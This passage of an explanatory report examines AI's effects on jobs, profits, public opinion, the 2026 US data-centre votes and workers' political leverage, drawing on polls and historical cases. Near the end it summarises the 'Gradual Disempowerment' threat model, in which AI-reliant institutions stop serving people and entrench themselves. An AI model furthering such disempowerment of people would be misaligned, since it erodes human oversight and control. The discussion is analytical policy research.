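Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Microsoft reports that the number of American software developers rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, and that in March 2026 it was still about 4% higher than a year earlier. Cheaper programming may have led companies to order more software, which would be consistent with the productivity effect. At Anthropic, however, Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring as AI agents spread.

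An occupation can grow while becoming harder for beginners to enter. If a city has 1,000 developers and 200 of them are under 26, the number of young developers can fall by a fifth while the total rises by 4%, provided firms employ 80 more older ones. The record total doesn't help a computer science graduate without a job. Students who chose programming in 2021 picked their career before the technology arrived, as did the young West German tradesmen in Duncombe's study.

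Results also depend on how researchers decide which occupations are exposed to AI. Many use records of what people ask Claude to do, which gives programmers a lot of weight. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) therefore compares estimates based on consumer use of Claude, business use of Claude and use of Microsoft Copilot.

### Forecasts for the next few years

None of these studies shows what more capable AI will do, so predictions rest on models or on people's expectations. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, published by Anthropic, models the American economy in 2030. If AI raises economic growth to at most about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages stay flat or rise, depending on the industry. If growth is faster than ever before, the country becomes far richer, but office and professional workers face worse pay and job prospects. These results depend on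 assumptions about how capable AI becomes and how widely companies use it.

In Anthropic's survey, 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. More than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing theirs. These answers show whom people worry about, not whether junior staff were losing their jobs.

Automation can also change the jobs that remain. Anthropic's January report estimated what work would be left if people stopped doing the tasks Claude already performs. Travel agents would lose complex trip planning and keep the routine work of selling tickets and collecting payments. Property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiating contracts. Although Claude could do part of both jobs, travel agents' pay might fall while property managers' pay rose.

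### Who receives the profits

Early in the AI boom, the largest profits went to suppliers. Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most of the chips used for AI, made $72.9 billion in profit in the year to January 2025. *The New York Times* reported in September 2024 that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expected to lose about $5 billion that year. An American firm's spending on AI can therefore become income for a chip designer in California or a chip factory in Taiwan before the firm saves anything.

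Investors can gain even sooner, because share prices rise when people expect higher profits. If AI added $1 trillion to the value of American households' shares and the gain followed current ownership, the richest tenth of households would gain an average of about $65,000 each, and the poorer half about $170. Based on an estimate by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, households would then spend about $32 billion more a year, which would support jobs where shareholders live. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns shares might benefit too, but only if the fund pays out more.

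Data centres bring money to places that have no AI companies. Virginia has more of them than any other US state. The state legislature's audit commission reported in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that up to 1,500 people may work on a site at the height of construction, but that a typical data centre employs only about 50 once it is running. Landowners and electricity companies also earn money from data centres, often for much longer than the builders do.

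Local governments can gain more from data centres than local workers do. In five Virginia counties and cities with established data centres, the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. The highest share was in Loudoun County, a suburb of Washington that already had one of the highest household incomes in the United States. Much of the revenue comes from taxes on computers, which lose value quickly, so it lasts only if companies keep buying new ones.

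## How the public has reacted to AI, and whether its reaction has force

Chip makers, shareholders and a few counties with data centres have received much of the money from AI so far. In polls, most people in rich countries do not expect to be the next to benefit. The 2026 elections gave voters in the United States their first chance to act on this pessimism, and they used that chance mainly to oppose data centres.

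### What people expect from AI

In August 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,410 US adults whether AI would benefit or harm them personally. 24% expected to benefit and 43% expected harm. Among AI experts, 76% expected to benefit. Pew also found that 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts.

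People worry more about the country's jobs than about their own. In a separate Pew survey of American workers, 32% thought AI would leave them with fewer job opportunities in the long run, and 6% expected more. In a 2025 British poll for the Trades Union Congress, 51% of adults said they were concerned about AI's effect on their job.

Pew has also asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025, when only 10% were more excited. Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the release of ChatGPT, and the figure barely changed over the next two years even as AI improved. Opinion may have worsened since. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reports that a growing share of Americans felt more negative than positive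 about AI in polls from early 2026.

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about it, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, which Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* summarises, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, so its samples in poorer countries have a larger share of city dwellers and graduates than the population does. But South Korea is rich, so income can't explain the whole difference between countries.

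Many Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it can do it well. In Pew's 2024 survey, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. A University of Pennsylvania survey from May 2026, which Bove cites, found that 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government was doing "too little" to regulate AI. Yet in a March 2026 NBC News poll, only 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better, and 19% thought Democrats would.

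Trust in government to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In Pew's 25-country survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. A government that people trust can make mistakes with AI and correct them. The American government might get little credit for passing a strict AI law, because so many people would expect the law to fail.

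### Where exposed workers live, and how they vote

The workers most exposed to AI tend to live in places that vote Democratic. Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* (2026) ranked American counties by the share of their workers whose jobs involve tasks that AI could do. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, although Donald Trump won more than four-fifths of all counties. The 100 include Manhattan, counties in the San Francisco Bay Area and the county around Seattle.

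The older map of exposure to automation looked very different. After the 2018 midterms, Brookings' *Automation perpetuates the red-blue divide* ranked congressional districts by how much of their work existing technology could automate, which gave factory and transport jobs high scores. Democrats represented 4 of the 50 most exposed districts and all 50 of the least exposed. Actual robot adoption and competition from Chinese imports were also mostly outside the big cities.

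| | Robots | Chinese imports | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed places | Midwestern car regions | Southeastern and northeastern factory towns | Large, well-educated cities |
| Most exposed workers | Machine operators | Furniture and clothing workers | Office and computer workers |
| Measured shift in presidential votes | Towards Republicans | Towards Republicans | Unclear |

Brookings attributes the new pattern to the kinds of jobs in cities, not to ideology. *The Politics of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, supports this. Democrats work in occupations more exposed to AI and for employers more supportive of it, but the difference between the parties disappears among people with similar jobs and skills. Beliefs may be starting to diverge by party anyway. Through 2025, Democrats and Republicans saw about the same risk of losing their job to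 AI, but by early 2026 they differed by 4.2 percentage points.

A backlash among office workers might not help the right the way the backlash over robots did. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, found that AI adoption raised the Democratic vote share in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They attribute the rise partly to improving local economies and partly to changes in who lived and voted there. These results come mostly from places where AI was bringing jobs, so they are weak evidence of how a city would vote if AI eliminated jobs.

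Exposed voters also affect elections more in some places than in others. If AI eliminates jobs in Manhattan, the Democratic majority there may shrink or grow without changing who wins. Arizona and Georgia are also highly exposed, according to Bove, and both are swing states that Trump won in 2024. In such states, AI could affect a national result by swaying one or two voters in a hundred, much as robots or imports may have done in 2016.

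### The elections of November 2026

Several candidates who campaigned against data centres won important races. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Political groups funded by the AI industry spent millions of dollars and won little, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

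But Democrats did well almost everywhere that November. They gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, many of them in places where data centres were not a major issue, so Brown might have won without his advertisements.

How much voters say AI influenced their vote depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In the NBC News exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took such answers as proof of the issue's importance. But 90% said the same about government corruption and 89% about the cost of living. When the polling firm TrueDot asked voters to choose a single most important issue, only 3% chose data centres.

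TrueDot tested the effect of question wording by splitting its survey sample at random (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and might have preferred a low number, but because the split was random, the 24-point gap is good evidence that direct questions exaggerate the issue's effect on votes.

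The results were much clearer where voters could decide on data centres directly. On 3 November they sided with restrictions in 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Lundry, who built a separate tracker, counts 46 of 47.

Maine accounts for most of the difference. Lundry includes seven temporary bans there, while Ballotpedia lists three. The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* confirms the higher number and also reports a permanent ban in North Berwick. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker itself, notes that Maine's state government does not report results for local questions, so anyone counting them has to ask each town. The two counts probably differ on the other two measures because they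 define a vote on data centres differently.

Harwood, North Dakota, is the exception in both counts. Voters there rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects. The rule did not mention data centres, so the result is weak evidence that residents want a data centre.

The table shows Lundry's averages for each type of measure.

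| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Decisions on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary bans in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rules that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| A financial guarantee for projects seeking tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

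These places are not typical of the country. Ohio alone held 21 of the votes, and residents often had to collect signatures to get a measure on the ballot, which they would do only where many people already objected. But the exit polls found similar opposition among voters across the country. In the CBS News poll, 76% opposed a data centre in their community, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans.

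### Why towns reject data centres

People living near a data centre can see its drawbacks. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists demand for water and electricity, noise from cooling systems and generators, and the large amount of land used. Supporters point to jobs and tax revenue, but a typical centre in Virginia employs only about 50 people once it is running. Most of the gains go to the company's shareholders and to customers who may live on another continent.

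Suppose a data centre employs 50 people and adds $10 a month to the electricity bills of 20,000 nearby households. Together the households pay an extra $2.4 million a year, and at least 19,950 of them have nobody working there. Those households have no reason to vote for the data centre unless the local government spends the new tax revenue on something they notice. Automation usually benefits many people a little and hurts a few people a lot, but in this case many people lose, and they all live in the same voting district.

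Electricity bills are the most common worry about data centres. In the TrueDot survey, 23% of voters named them as their main concern, ahead of harms from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their bill.

Voters who say data centres raise electricity bills are right in some regions. The independent monitor of PJM, the power grid that serves Ohio and Virginia, estimated that data centres accounted for about $9.3 billion of the cost of reserving power plants for 2025–26. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that in states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. The effect on a household's bill therefore depends on whether the grid has spare capacity and on who pays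 to expand it.

Some of the anger is about who decides. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres, and residents forced a vote. The project reportedly collapsed months before the election, but about 80% still voted to overturn the rezoning. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% said the facilities had. Ruddock quotes an organiser in El Paso who says rural Texans saw the state closing their schools while it gave billions to data centres. People in places that haven't yet shared in earlier economic gains can see a tax break for a technology company as proof that the government had money all along.

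Other countries had disputes over data centres before AI became a popular worry. In 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 23,000 people, approved a huge data centre for Meta, Facebook's owner. A local party that opposed it won the most seats in the election of March 2022, and Meta dropped the plan that July. In Chile, residents of Cerrillos, part of Santiago, fought a Google data centre over its water use during a long drought. A court partly reversed the permit in 2024, and Google agreed to redesign the centre. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, the grid operator had already restricted new connections around Dublin without a referendum.

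### Are data centres a substitute for fear of job loss?

People who fear losing their jobs to AI may be voting against data centres because they can't vote on whether an employer buys AI software. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that opposition to AI is partly due to fears about employment. If those fears were the main cause of the local votes, a data centre in another state should worry people almost as much as one nearby, since either could run the software that replaces them.

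Opposition to data centres is stronger closer to home, however. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40% opposed them in the country, 52% in the state and 65% in their own town. Zeewolde's voters turned against Meta eight months before the release of ChatGPT, when few people expected AI to take office jobs. The American measures were mostly in small towns, while the most exposed workers live in large cities.

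Some of the 40% who oppose data centres nationally could still do so because they fear AI, and that fear may bring people to protests who would otherwise stay at home. A survey that asked the same people about their jobs, their electricity bills and a local project could show how much the fear contributes. On present evidence, job fears add to a dispute that is mostly about bills, land and local control. A company that resolved those three issues might win support in many towns even if residents still worried about work.

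Fear of job loss has exceeded measured layoffs. Employers cited AI in 121,401 job cuts announced between January and October 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Cameron reports. That is about a fifth of the cuts the firm counted, but less than 0.1% of American jobs. In October, just before the election, employers cited AI in only 1,265 cuts. These figures may overstate AI's effect, because executives can blame it for cuts they wanted to make anyway, or understate it, because a firm that stops hiring graduates announces no layoffs.

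The fears could still prove right. Economists at Goldman Sachs see no wave of AI layoffs yet but expect larger effects after 2027. They note that in past recessions, employment in routine occupations dropped sharply and did not recover. If AI follows that pattern, the job losses would come during a downturn, when voters seem to react most strongly to economic shocks.

### What votes against data centres can change

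Local votes can stop a data center from being built, and enough of them can make AI more expensive. J.P. Morgan's Stephanie Aliaga, whom Cameron quotes, expects longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays. She also says that earlier attempts to slow construction were either temporary or made little progress. In 2026, for example, Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause on data center construction, though her elected successor has said she would sign one.

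Banning data centres gives a town no control over how companies use AI. If Wilmington blocks a data centre, the developer can build in another county, and an insurance company in Wilmington can still use the same AI system to replace its claims staff. The town avoids the noise and higher bills but gives up the tax revenue, without making its office workers' jobs any safer. Residents have more influence if they bargain, since a developer that needs a particular site may agree to pay for power lines or fund a school. That influence lasts only while the developer needs their permission, and once the data centre is running, the town depends on the taxes it pays.

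### Did workers have power because others needed them?

Workers in past waves of automation had a stronger kind of leverage because employers needed their labour and governments needed their taxes and, in wartime, their military service. If AI makes most human work unnecessary, people could lose this leverage just when they need it to claim a share of the gains.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), argue that ruling elites gave ordinary people the vote to prevent revolution. Poor people could threaten the elite only occasionally, for instance during a bad harvest. The elite could promise them money in such a year, but everyone knew it could stop paying once the danger had passed. Suppose the poor can threaten revolt in one year out of ten and receive £10 each in that year, which averages £1 a year over the decade. If they want £5 a year,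 a temporary payment won't satisfy them, but the vote might, because it lets them claim money in quiet years too.

Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested part of this theory in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). They counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the elections of 1830 and 1831, held before and after most of the riots. Candidates who favoured extending the vote did better in 1831 in constituencies with more riots nearby. The new Parliament passed the Reform Act in 1832.

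The rioters gained little from the act, which mainly gave the vote to middle-class men. Courts had already hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The case also complicates the idea that power comes from being needed at work, because threshing machines had made farm labourers less valuable to farmers, yet the labourers could still frighten voters by burning barns. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered a different explanation for the wider vote in 2004. They argued that much of the elite wanted it because it would make politicians spend on public services such as sanitation instead of favours. If they are right, threats mattered less than Acemoglu and Robinson think.

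Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They do not assume a sudden takeover or a malicious machine. Their reasoning has four main steps:

- Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
- AI gradually replaces people in these roles because it is cheaper or better.
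- Companies and governments then lose less by ignoring what people want.
- Those that rely most on AI grow richer and use their influence over law and public opinion to protect their position, which makes the change hard to reverse.

Workers could lose much of the leverage they have as taxpayers. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that money comes from wages. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies would have more reason to serve those companies' interests. It could also use AI for surveillance and policing, which would make it harder for people to riot as farm labourers did in 1830.

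Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many workers. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Oil may therefore do more to keep autocrats in power than to destroy an established democracy. That is some comfort to countries that already hold free elections, though the comparison with automation is limited because Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

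### Votes, law, ownership and time

Voters can have power without being useful to employers. Most British pensioners do no paid work, but governments have courted them because they vote in large numbers. From 2011, the state pension normally rose by whichever was highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%, even as the same governments cut benefits for people of working age. Pensioners are an imperfect comparison for people displaced by automation, because pensioners' children pay the taxes that fund pensions and expect pensions of their own, and because no democracy has yet had a majority of voters who were not needed at work.

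British history also suggests that people would depend on their votes more than they did in the past. Real wages more than doubled in the sixty years after 1840, but most working men could not vote until the reforms of 1867 and 1884. Much of their gain came from growing industries' demand for workers. If AI removed that demand, voters would have to win through taxes and public payments what earlier generations received as wages. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory explains why people might get the vote, and does not imply that they would lose it as soon as they became less threatening to elites. The more immediate danger is that they keep the vote while parties come to depend on a few very rich donors. The AI industry's poor results in 2026 suggest that money can't yet buy elections on this subject.

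Laws can protect people who have no economic leverage, as they protect children and people too ill to work. Courts can also delay a government that wants to take rights away. But judges rely on officials to obey them, and a legislature can change most laws about taxes and benefits by an ordinary vote.

Owning shares gives people an income that doesn't depend on their work. At present it would protect few people, because the poorer half of American households owns about 1% of corporate shares. A public fund could spread ownership, though its payments would still depend on politics. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Shares in a person's own name are harder to take away, but someone who needs money can sell them and lose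 the income.

Workers may also keep their leverage for much longer than Kulveit and colleagues fear. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to change how they work. That last step took decades with electricity, and they expect the same with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect many people to move into jobs that involve directing and checking AI. This work is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, though employees are building software to do part of it.

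Public opposition could slow adoption. In an analysis that Cameron describes, Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek contrast a future of widespread job losses with one in which regulation and public scepticism keep the effects on workers manageable. Voters who are still needed at work could use the extra years to secure shares, pensions or legal rights.

But slow automation can also divide workers. If AI replaces translators in one year and bookkeepers a few years later, each group is a small minority when it loses its work. Most other voters still have jobs and enjoy the cheaper services, as most people in Britain enjoyed cheaper cloth while the handloom weavers' pay collapsed. A sudden loss of work across many occupations would do more damage, but it would also give far more people a reason to vote together.
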